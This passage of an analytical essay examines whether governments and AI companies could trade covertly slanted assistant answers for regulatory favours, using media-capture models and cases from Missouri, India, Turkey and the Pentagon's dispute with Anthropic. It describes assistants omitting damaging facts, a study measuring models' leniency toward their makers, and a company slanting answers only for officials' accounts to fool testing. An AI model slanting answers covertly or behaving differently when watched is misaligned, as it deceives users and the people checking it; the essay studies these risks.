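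The experiments also changed the assistant for scattered individuals, whose friends and colleagues used ordinary ones. If the most popular assistant in a country left out the rail contract for everybody, users would be less likely to hear about it from other people. But the auditor, the opposition and rival newspapers would have millions of chances to discover the omission, and people who felt misled might turn against both the company and the minister. An experiment on individuals can't show which effect would be stronger.

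The effect also depends on the subject. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans hold firm opinions on it, and they expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Covert slant is therefore unlikely to change many minds about a well-known prime minister. A rail contract that ran over budget is more like the Massachusetts ballot measure, because most people have no view of it until somebody tells them about it. A company could do more for a minister by slanting answers about the contract than by slanting answers about whether the government deserves another term.

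### The ceiling on an owner's power

Because so much is untested, a worst-case estimate of what an owner could achieve is useful. The economist Andrea Prat proposed a way to calculate this, partly for regulators who judge media mergers. It starts from a source's attention share, which is the average share of voters' attention that the source receives. If a voter follows five news sources, each gets a fifth of that voter's attention. Voters who don't follow a source count as zero in its average.

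In *Where do people get their news?*, Kennedy and Prat derive the ceiling from an election in which a challenger would win a share s of the vote against a government candidate if reporting were unbiased. The owner of a source with attention share a then slants it as far as possible towards the government. In the worst case, voters are credulous, which means they take what they read at face value and don't try to detect or correct for the slant. A share a of the electorate then votes for the government, however it would otherwise have voted. These voters come from both camps in proportion to their size, so the challenger's share falls to (1 − a) × s.

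The election is tied when (1 − a) × s = 1/2, which means that s = 1/(2(1 − a)). Without the manipulation, the challenger would have led by s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Substituting for s gives the largest lead the owner can wipe out:

a/(1 − a)

A source with a third of all attention could overturn a lead of up to 50 percentage points. A challenger who would have won by 75% to 25% loses a third of their votes and ends up with 50%. If only a share v of voters are credulous and the rest are immune, the largest lead the source could overturn falls from a/(1 − a) to va/(1 − va), where a is the source's share of attention.

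If 10% of voters use an assistant as one of five equal sources, its attention share is a fifth of 10%, or 2%, and the ceiling is 0.02/0.98, a lead of about two points. If 40% of voters in future gave assistants half of their news attention, and one company had 60% of that use, the company's attention share would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%, and the ceiling would be 0.12/0.88, a lead of about 13.6 points. The table also includes the BBC, which had the largest attention share of any organisation in the 36 countries that Kennedy and Prat studied, using a 2017 survey.

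| Source | Attention share | Largest lead it could overturn if all voters are credulous | If a quarter are | If 9% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant used by 10% of voters, one of five sources | 2% | 2.0 points | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Dominant assistant in the possible future | 12% | 13.6 points | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| BBC, 2017 | 34% | 51.5 points | 9.3 | 3.2 |

The last column uses a figure from Prat's *Media Power* (2015). When he adjusted his model to match the measured effect of Fox News, he estimated that 91% of voters were immune to manipulation, and the power of the big American media groups fell to about a tenth of the ceiling. He still gave the largest, Murdoch's News Corp, a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election. That calibration rests on one television channel in one election, so the 9% may not hold for people who use assistants.

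These numbers are upper bounds, not forecasts of what an owner would do or achieve. Prat assumes an owner who cares only about who wins, loses no customers by lying and faces no response from other outlets. An AI company that wants a merger approved also has to consider its customers, who can switch to a competing assistant more easily than habitual viewers can give up the evening news.

For a rough estimate, suppose half of the assistant's users initially oppose the government, and covert slant changes the votes of 1% of them, as in the basic-income experiment. If one voter in ten uses the assistant, 0.05% of the electorate changes sides and the government gains 0.1 points on the challenger. In the possible future, where the company reaches 24% of voters, the gain is about a quarter of a point, against a ceiling of 13.6. If the assistant instead changed the votes of 21% of opponents, as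 the open conversations did, the government would gain about two points even with today's smaller audience, roughly the ceiling in the first row. That would require every user to have such a conversation just before voting, and votes on candidates to be as easy to change as votes on basic income.

The ceiling may also be too low. The formula a/(1 − a) describes voters who take in very little news, and Prat gets higher figures when he assumes some of them take in more. Kennedy and Prat weight all of a person's sources equally because their survey didn't record time spent, but a voter may glance at four newspapers and put every serious question to one assistant. They also count all of an owner's outlets together. For AI companies, that would mean adding Google's search summaries and YouTube to Gemini, or the social network X to Grok, so the assistant's attention share alone would understate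 what its owner has to offer a government.

Attention share also treats a voter's sources as independent of one another, so it leaves out the influence an assistant gains when users ask it whether a newspaper is reliable.

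## What governments can offer AI companies or threaten them with

Covert slant in a popular assistant might gain a government about a tenth of a percentage point today, so few ministers would offer much for it. But a minister can sometimes offer a decision that matters enormously to the company while giving up nothing. The table lists six kinds of decision that AI companies want, with one example of each.

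| Decision | Example | Money involved | Can officials aim it at one company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state AI laws | The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | unknown | no |
| Chip export licences | The US Commerce Department licensed Microsoft in September 2025 to ship advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates | part of a planned $15.2 billion investment | yes |
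| Public contracts | The Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts in July 2025 | up to $200 million each | yes |
| Merger and antitrust decisions | The US Justice Department cleared Google's purchase of the security company Wiz in November 2025 | $32 billion price | yes |
| Copyright | The British government proposed in December 2024 to let AI companies train on protected works unless the owner opts out | unknown, but Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books | no |
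| Data-centre permits | A Tennessee county approved 15 gas turbines for xAI's data centre in July 2025 | not public | yes |

The sums show the size of the business at stake, which is more than the decisions were worth. If the Justice Department had blocked the Wiz purchase, Google would not have acquired the company but would have kept its $32 billion. Nothing suggests that an assistant's answers influenced any of these decisions.

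A favour can reward a company for softening its answers only if its competitors don't receive it too. If Congress overrode state AI laws, every developer would benefit, including one whose assistant criticised the president. The override is the industry's top legislative priority and has failed twice in Congress, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026), an AFP report. Companies have good reason to lobby for it together, but little reason to risk their own assistant's reputation for it. However, lawmakers can write a threshold or an exemption that fits a single company. Hungary's government did something similar when it exempted the merger of friendly media outlets from competition review.

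For a trade to work, the official who benefits from the answers must also control the decision. The turbine permit came from a county health department, which gains nothing from what Grok tells people about the president. In September 2025 a federal judge decided that Google need not sell its Chrome browser, although the Justice Department had asked for a sale. Export licences and defence contracts suit a trade with a national government better, because they come from departments whose heads the president can dismiss. Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" already openly ties federal contracts to content by making political neutrality a condition for the models that agencies buy.

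Officials also have powers that can punish a company but not reward it, such as the power to prosecute it or block its product. They have used these powers, or threatened to, when an AI assistant said something they disliked about a politician.

### Missouri: a ranking of presidents

Digital Policy Alert's *Missouri Attorney General requested infomation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta* reports that the state's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the four companies on 9 July 2025 about their assistants. His complaint, set out in his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, was that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In Trump's defence, Bailey cited the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's decision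 to move the American embassy to Jerusalem. JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reports that the assistants had mentioned Trump's use of the word "shylock" and his association with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes.

Bailey demanded all internal records on how the companies select or censor what goes into their models, and an explanation of whether they coach their algorithms to treat political views differently. He cited Missouri's law against deceptive business practices, since the companies advertise their assistants as neutral. He also suggested they could lose the federal protection from liability for what users post on their platforms.

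Part of this is reasonable. A company that advertised a neutral assistant but secretly tuned it against a politician would be deceiving its customers, and the records Bailey wanted would reveal any exchange of favours. But a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is a matter of opinion, and Bailey treated the ranking he preferred as historical fact.

Two law professors told the technology newsletter Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop serving the National Rifle Association. Genevieve Lakier said that Bailey likewise could not use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how companies' products describe Trump. Evelyn Douek doubted that the law would decide the matter if companies found it easier to appease officials. Platformer's *The campaign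 to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not reply. Kazaryan and Haek, writing for the Future of Free Speech, a research group, also describe the letters as jawboning and note that Bailey himself had led a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of it.

Whether the answers changed is unknown, and a single kinder ranking a week later would have proved little.

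Platformer also asked why Bailey had not written to xAI, whose chatbot Grok had just praised Hitler. Sparing a friendly company from an investigation would be a favour. But Musk and Trump had quarrelled in public a month earlier, so July 2025 was an odd time to do Musk a favour. Bailey's complaint was also about how chatbots ranked Trump, not about antisemitic chatbots in general.

A month later the Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI companies' contracts with news publishers, according to *MRC Warns Trump Admin* (2025) on the group's own site, NewsBusters. The group counted 21 left-leaning outlets and two right-leaning ones with such contracts, though it had political ratings for only 39 of 97 agreements. A regulator who acted on this request would influence which newspapers an assistant learns from or quotes, and users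 would find that much harder to notice than a changed ranking.

### India: a question about Modi

In February 2024, about two months before India's general election, a journalist asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", the South China Morning Post reported. When asked a similar question about Trump, Gemini suggested a Google search, according to The Tribune, and it was also guarded about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

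The journalist asked Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, to take note, and he responded in less than 12 hours, according to The Wire. He said the answer violated India's rules for internet companies and several provisions of the criminal code. Deccan Herald reports that he copied his post to Google and the ministry, and that the ministry then planned a formal notice demanding an explanation.

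Google said it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini might not be reliable on politics and current events. This is the only one of the three cases in which the company said it had acted on the particular complaint, though it did not say what it had changed.

On 1 March the ministry advised large platforms to get the government's permission before releasing AI models that were unreliable or still in testing, and warned them not to undermine the electoral process. The Internet Governance Project (2024), a research group, links this advisory to Gemini's answer and the approaching election. On 12 March Google announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory and dropped the request that platforms get permission.

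Google limited political answers, and three days later the ministry withdrew its burdensome permission requirement. This could have been a private trade, but both steps also have ordinary explanations. In December 2023, before anyone in India complained, Google had announced similar limits for the American election. Indian start-ups had protested against the permission requirement, and ISAS (2024), the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, interprets the revision as an attempt to leave developers room to innovate.

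The complaint had some merit, because Gemini had treated Modi less cautiously than two other leaders. But if Google fixed this by making Gemini evasive about everyone, it deprived Indian voters of an answer about their prime minister shortly before they voted on whether to keep him.

### Turkey: insults from Grok

On 9 July 2025, the date of the Missouri letters, a Turkish court blocked access to some of Grok's content at the request of the authorities. They had complained of insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and to religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The insults were crude, and some were about Erdoğan's late mother. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, and Ankara's chief prosecutor opened a criminal investigation. Stockholm Center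 for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X’s AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe* reports that this was the country's first legal action against an AI chatbot.

On the same day, xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts and had started blocking hate speech before Grok posts it on X. Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes the statement, which did not specify the posts. Grok's praise of Hitler was causing outrage worldwide that week, so xAI would surely have acted without the Turkish court. A week later, xAI restored the instruction to be "politically incorrect", so the court probably had little lasting influence on how Grok talked.

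In September a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, citing national security and public order. The account was still accessible when bne IntelliNews reported the order in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*.

Turkish officials could read Grok's offending text because Grok replies to users publicly on a social network. The Indian minister learned of Gemini's answer from a screenshot. Officials can object only to answers they see, so the milder slant of private conversations has some protection from this kind of pressure.

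### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was about limits on military use of the model, not what Claude told voters. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in July 2025 and that autumn asked it to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and argued that existing law had not foreseen the surveillance that AI makes possible.

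On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so it had to sue in two courts.

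The Pentagon argued that a military cannot depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during fighting. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials call them in real time to request exceptions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company supplying something essential to a military mission while keeping control over its lawful uses.

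Anthropic answered that its restrictions were only written terms. It gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what the military asks the model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they use it.

Judge Rita Lin accepted this on 27 August 2026, ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Agencies later worked with the company on its new Mythos model. Lin did not see how officials could do either if they believed Anthropic might sabotage its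 own software. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. That left only its claim that it could not trust a company that behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that two of the three judges rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim and found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" to include simply operating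 or controlling a system with skill. A company's ability to influence its own model can therefore count as a security risk even if the company has no hostile motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at deception and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law before Judge Lin concerns what an "adversary" might do to a system, while the one in Washington concerns what "any person" might do. But the courts also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the difference in wording cannot explain.

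On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals decision, so the government had won under one law and lost under the other.

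The court's reasoning could apply to any AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Neomi Rao, one of the majority judges, called AI "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. Every developer trains and controls a black box. If that is enough to make a supplier risky, officials will exclude the companies they don't trust, which gives companies a reason to avoid criticising them. A company might also make its assistant cautious about what it says about the defence secretary, though nobody has shown that any company has done so. The ruling also concerns military purchasing, where judges traditionally defer to the government, and gives officials no power over a consumer chatbot.

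Anthropic presented evidence that the exclusion could lead to cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its rival OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's order. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for failing to support Trump, backing AI regulation and keeping its two limits. He was an angry party to the dispute, and the record doesn't establish that the failure to support Trump was a reason. Even if it wasn't, a chief executive who believes it was will conclude that political support affects contracts.

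### What companies already give

AI companies and their leaders already give a great deal to governments and politicians. OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, are among Trump's biggest donors, and an industry campaign called Leading the Future raised $100 million to support friendly candidates in the 2026 midterm elections, according to TechCentral.ie. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, and all four appear on the White House's list of donors to its new ballroom.

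Three owners of AI assistants also paid to settle lawsuits that Trump had brought over his suspended social media accounts, and broadcasters paid to settle his lawsuits over their coverage of him. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million, X about $10 million and YouTube, which belongs to Google, $24.5 million.

AI companies also give governments cheap products and promises. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their assistants to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Google asked for less than 50 cents. On 29 September 2026, the day America.gov opened, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, with Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors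 by the end of the year. The president gets an agreement to announce, and the companies may hope that it makes a stricter law less likely. Anthropic was on the list days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from military supply, which suggests that a government and a company can still cooperate during a dispute when each has something the other needs.

Lobbying employs far more people than all of this. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group cited by AFP. In Brussels the technology industry spent €151 million on lobbying in a year, 55% more than in 2021.

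Researchers who study this influence have concentrated on these familiar methods. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting by the industry, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and seven media capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted the methods into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most frequent were attempts to shape public debate and evasions or contested interpretations of the law, and a common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Both studies rely on what experts and journalists have noticed, so a hidden arrangement over an assistant's answers would be unlikely to appear in either. They do show that companies have many other ways to win over a regulator.

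Favourable answers would probably add little where companies can spend freely on politics. A donor can give $100 million openly, and the politician knows at once how much it is. Answers would be worth more in countries such as France and Canada, which ban corporate donations to parties. Favourable answers are also harder for voters to discount than a campaign advertisement, and harder for a rival party to match than a donation, because the party can't easily get the country's most popular assistant to describe it more favourably.

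The complaints from Missouri, India and Turkey all concerned an unflattering or insulting description of a leader, which suggests that officials may care about something other than votes. None concerned a report like the invented auditor's, which might have cost the government support on a matter of policy. A company can easily remove an insult, and a proud leader may value that more than its electoral effect justifies. The company might then offer kind answers as a courtesy alongside a donation or an investment pledge, much as Leveson thought Murdoch and British prime ministers understood each other without asking.

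### Threats, lobbying and the missing trade

Bailey's letters and the Indian minister's accusation were threats, and Turkey's court orders were punishments. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic and then punished it, over the company's limits on use and, in Judge Lin's view, over its criticism. The donations and the Accord count as lobbying or buying general goodwill. No company in these cases has been shown to give a government more favourable answers in return for a decision. The Indian case comes closest, because Google said it had dealt with the complaint and the ministry later dropped a demand, but both had other reasons to act as they did.

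Public cases are a biased sample, though. An official who has an understanding with a company can phone to complain about an answer instead of writing an open letter, so the disputes that become news mostly involve companies and officials with no such arrangement. A threat can also turn into a trade after press coverage ends, if the company quietly adjusts its answers and the official drops the case.

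## Whether such a bargain would hold

A minister and an AI company may both want a trade but be unable to make one. To hide a story, the government must keep nearly everyone who could report it quiet, and it must have enough to offer all of them. Each side must also trust the other to deliver its part of a deal that neither can mention in public.

### What silence costs a government

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a government with a scandal to hide and several news outlets that can all prove it. Outlets can't invent news, so the government can influence them only by paying for silence, and it makes each owner a private offer. People want to read about the scandal, and they divide evenly among the outlets that print it. If even one outlet prints it, every voter finds out and the government loses office.

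If five outlets have a story that the government wants to suppress, the government has to pay the value of the whole audience five times, once to each owner. Each outlet would earn only a fifth of that value if all five printed the story, but an owner who expects the other four to keep quiet could win the entire audience by refusing the offer. Buying four owners is useless because the fifth would publish, so the government buys all of them or none.

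Let r be what the government gains by suppressing the story, n the number of independent outlets, and v what an outlet would earn as the only one to publish it. Getting a benefit to an owner may waste public money or carry a political risk, so let t be what it costs the government to deliver one unit of benefit. Silencing one outlet then costs t × v, and the government can afford to silence all of them when

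n × t × v ≤ r

(Besley and Prat write τ for t and a for v.) If the two sides are equal, the government breaks even by paying, and the proof does not settle whether it does so.

In the table below, r is 1,000 and v is 100, both invented. The first value of t comes from Hungary. Szeidl and Szucs reasoned that state-owned firms wasted money by advertising in friendly outlets that reached the wrong customers. In their 2017 working paper, they estimated that each dollar of favour cost the government about 1.9 dollars, including this waste. They compare this with a range of 1.17 to 1.21 from Schoenherr's research on public procurement in Korea. The last value of t is an assumption. A regulatory decision can be worth far more to a company than the minister gives up by making it, so t can fall below 1.

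| Cost of delivering one unit of benefit (t) | Cost of silencing one outlet | Most outlets the government can silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Hungarian advertising) | 190 | 5, for 950 |
| 1.2 (Korean procurement) | 120 | 8, for 960 |
| 0.5 (assumed for a regulatory decision) | 50 | 20, for exactly 1,000 |

At the Hungarian price, silencing a sixth outlet would raise the government's bill to 1,140, which is more than the silence is worth to it. If the government paid in decisions instead of advertising, it could silence twenty outlets instead of five, although at twenty it would be no better off than if it let the story run.

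Besley and Prat expect the ease of influencing an outlet to depend on who owns it. A government can easily reward an owner through the owner's other businesses, while an outlet with many small shareholders should be the hardest to influence. They also expect foreign owners to be more independent, but Telekom's alleged surrender to the government over Origo suggests that a foreign company with a licence to protect may not be.

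The evidence for the model as a whole is thin. Besley and Prat looked at 88 countries and found that where the five biggest newspapers had more than three-quarters of the market, heads of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse in those countries. They call this evidence crude and draw no causal conclusion. The causation could run the other way, because a ruler who stays for decades has time to get rid of newspapers.

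Adding media outlets may not always make capture harder. *The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) drops two of Besley and Prat's assumptions. It lets many voters take no interest in political news, so a single outlet can't inform everybody, and it lets an outlet's profit rise more than in proportion to its audience. As outlets multiply, each reaches fewer people, and the government can leave some outlets unbribed. An owner who refused a bribe would have to share the story with those outlets and would gain little by printing it, so owners accept smaller bribes. Under these conditions the total cost of the bribes can fall towards zero. Capture may therefore be easy with a handful of outlets, harder with more, and easy again with a great many weak ones.

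### How assistants change the sum

Suppose six companies run the assistants that nearly everyone uses. At the Hungarian price, with v at 100, the government could afford only five. But v is probably much lower for an AI company than for a newspaper. Few people choose an assistant for its news, and fewer still would switch to one because it alone mentioned an auditor's report. If v is 10 and the government pays in decisions at t = 0.5, buying all six companies costs 30. Each company also needs to change its policy only once to reach all its users, whereas a newspaper owner has to control editors story by story.

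Besley and Prat's model leaves out what an owner loses if the arrangement is exposed, but this is easy to add. An owner who sees a one-in-four chance of a scandal that would cost the company 400 will want 100 more than v. The price of six companies' silence then rises from 30 to 330. These numbers are invented too, but they suggest that fear of exposure would matter far more to an AI company than the readers it might lose by keeping quiet.

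Silence from AI assistants alone would also be worth much less to the minister than total silence, which is worth 1,000, because newspapers and broadcasters could still run the story. To justify a price of 30, it would have to be worth at least 3% as much as total silence. To justify a price of 330, it would have to be worth about a third as much, which is hard to believe while so few people get their news from AI assistants.

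Assistants do almost no reporting and rely on what newspapers, broadcasters and official bodies publish. In a version of the model where outlets choose how much to spend on investigation, Besley and Prat find that the government needs to buy only the outlets that spend most, because the others seldom discover anything. By that reasoning, a minister with a secret would pay the investigative newspapers first. An assistant becomes worth buying when the damaging document is already public, like the auditor's report, and the minister wants fewer people to hear of it.

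AI assistants may also make it cheaper for a government to buy favourable newspaper coverage, even if no AI company ever trades an answer for a regulatory favour. *Revealed*, a report by the British think tank IPPR, warns that AI companies threaten publishers' advertising and subscription income, especially where they reproduce articles without paying. Trombetta and Rossignoli's argument implies that a newspaper owner with lower profits will accept less in return for staying silent.

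Rival assistants limit what such a bargain can achieve. Some capable models are free to download, and their makers can't change or recall the copies that other people are already running. Someone could connect such a model to a search engine and offer an honest assistant cheaply, which matters because high costs of entry make capture easier in Besley and Prat's model. On Trombetta and Rossignoli's account, though, a government can ignore an assistant with few users. In Peru, Montesinos didn't buy off the cable station Channel N, whose audience McMillan and Zoido put at only tens of thousands because most Peruvians couldn't afford the fee. Ignoring the station worked until it obtained a tape too sensational for the other channels to ignore. News that an assistant had left out a sentence about a rail contract would spread less easily than film of a man handing over cash.

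Users can also ask two assistants the same question. This takes a minute, but people usually do it only when they already suspect something.

### Checking that the company delivers

Montesinos checked what the television owners broadcast. He told one of them that his staff transcribed programmes around the clock, and that he added up the time given to each subject, "how much in favor, how much against". A minister can't monitor an AI assistant this way, because its answers go to millions of people in private and vary from one to the next.

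The minister's staff could test the chatbot, though, by asking about the rail contract a hundred times in March and a hundred times in June. A single answer, like the rankings behind Missouri's complaint, proves little, but if 60 answers mentioned the auditor in March and only 20 did in June, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

Researchers have already measured much smaller biases. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models are more lenient towards the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 unflattering news stories about those companies and asked for comment in 25 different ways. Other models then scored how favourable each reply was. The analysis controlled for each model's general leniency and for how damaging each story was, to isolate any extra leniency a model showed towards its own maker.

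On a scale where 0 means equal treatment and 1 the greatest possible favouritism, Finke and Casper measured about 0.15 for xAI's models, 0.08 for DeepSeek's, 0.05 for Anthropic's and 0.04 for OpenAI's. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear tilt. They argue that ordinary users would not notice the effect, which appears only in a large statistical comparison. They don't know its cause. A company might have trained for it on purpose or included its employees' writing in the training text, or the model might have come to protect its maker without anyone intending it.

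A minister could detect a change in the answers more easily than these researchers, because the minister would know which question to ask and roughly when the answers should change. But the test that reassures the minister would also expose the company, since anyone with the March answers could run it, including the opposition.

The company can also cheat the test by giving more favourable answers only to accounts it recognises as belonging to officials. Timoneda points out that outsiders know little about whether assistants adapt their political answers to the user. A minister would be in the same position, and might grant regulatory favours in return for a slant that only the ministry saw.

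### Keeping each other to the deal

Whichever side delivers second can also cheat. If the company softens its answers in June, the minister can still block the purchase in July, and no court will hear the complaint. If the minister approves first, the company can put the auditor's criticism back the next morning. Montesinos got round this by paying in monthly instalments. He also made Channel 2 give him a letter of credit for each month's money, which he promised to destroy once the channel had done its part. A minister can't grant a merger approval in instalments, so renewable contracts and export licences would suit this kind of trade better.

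A deal without a contract can last if each side expects to need the other again. Suppose that slanting its answers costs the company c each year, in lost users, uneasy staff and the risk of scandal, and that it receives favours worth f each year. It could stop slanting and still collect one more year's favours, but after that the government would give it nothing. Let d be the value the company puts on a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now, which depends partly on whether the same government will still be in office. Staying in the deal is worth (f − c)/(1 − d) in total, while cheating is worth f. The company therefore does better to keep its word when

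d × f ≥ c

If f is 100 and c is 40, d must be at least 0.4. A company that values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, and is sure the government will survive, has a d of 0.9 and keeps to the deal. If it thinks the government has a one-in-three chance of surviving, d falls to 0.3 and it does better to defect. The deal is therefore weakest before an election that the government expects to lose, which is when the minister needs it most. The Sun's switch to Labour weeks before the party's 1997 victory fits this pattern, though there are other possible explanations for it.

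Szeidl and Szucs suggest that something similar may have held the Hungarian arrangement together. They call it a relational contract, an understanding that lasts because both parties value what they expect from each other in the future. It would explain why the government kept paying friendly outlets so wastefully, since it was buying loyalty as well as coverage. It would also explain why the payments could stop suddenly when Simicska and Orbán fell out in 2015.

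### Staff, leaks and things left unsaid

A secret deal needs people to carry it out. Montesinos's network had more than 1,600 members, and he relied partly on their guilt. McMillan and Zoido note that the parties to a corrupt deal depend on each other because either could denounce the other. That would keep an owner and a minister quiet, but not an engineer at an AI company who changed a list of sources on instruction. The engineer has taken no bribe and may have done nothing illegal, so would risk less by going to a newspaper, though it could mean losing a job and perhaps some valuable shares. Even if no employee talked, the company would still have records of its instructions and of who changed them.

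An unspoken understanding removes much of this danger, because there is no contract to leak, no order to refuse, and no promise definite enough to break. Montesinos had signed receipts, but he liked to talk as if his dealings were unspoken. He told one visitor that friends do not say "hey, I give you this so that you do this". When he agreed to help one television owner, the owner replied that he was at Montesinos's disposal for anything in return.

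At an AI company, such an understanding might consist of a chief executive remarking that the minister is sensitive to criticism and that the purchase matters. The policy team might then tighten its rule on criticism of office-holders, sincerely believing that it was being cautious. Nobody on the team would have knowingly done anything wrong, and an investigator who read every message might find only a sensible discussion of accuracy.

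Vagueness makes the trade less useful, however. The minister can't tell whether softer answers are deliberate, and the company doesn't know what it has earned. An unspoken understanding can produce general goodwill over several years, but it is an unreliable way to get one auditor's report played down before a particular decision. If the minister has to call the company about the report, the understanding becomes explicit.

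### Other countries and the next government

AI companies offer their assistants in many countries, so they have more governments to please and a slant is more likely to be discovered. A company can limit a slant to one country or language, but journalists and emigrants can compare the answers with those given elsewhere. A favour for one government also invites requests from others. If Google were known to have softened Gemini's answers about one prime minister in return for a favourable regulatory decision, it would find it hard to tell another that it doesn't make such deals.

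Elections create a more immediate risk. The Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026 and will gain the power to subpoena documents and testimony when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Before the vote, *Corporate America's Trump trap* (Basu, 2026) reported that they were preparing "a barrage of subpoenas" for executives who had courted the president. House Democrats also demanded that Trump preserve his conversations with Grok (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*).

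*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers plan to investigate. Many of its entries for late November concern Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. On 23 November Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board referred to input from senior levels of the US government. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for speaker, promised a wide-ranging investigation of the company and the Commerce Department. Some Republicans also had questions, including Senator John Curtis, who asked, "Who in our government weighed in?"

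Nvidia's case doesn't involve an assistant's answers, but an AI company that had softened its assistant's answers before a merger approval would face the same questions, and its executives would have to answer them under oath. The company can't assume that its correspondence will stay private once its friends lose control of the committees. In Hungary, some of the advertising contracts became public within months of Orbán's defeat.

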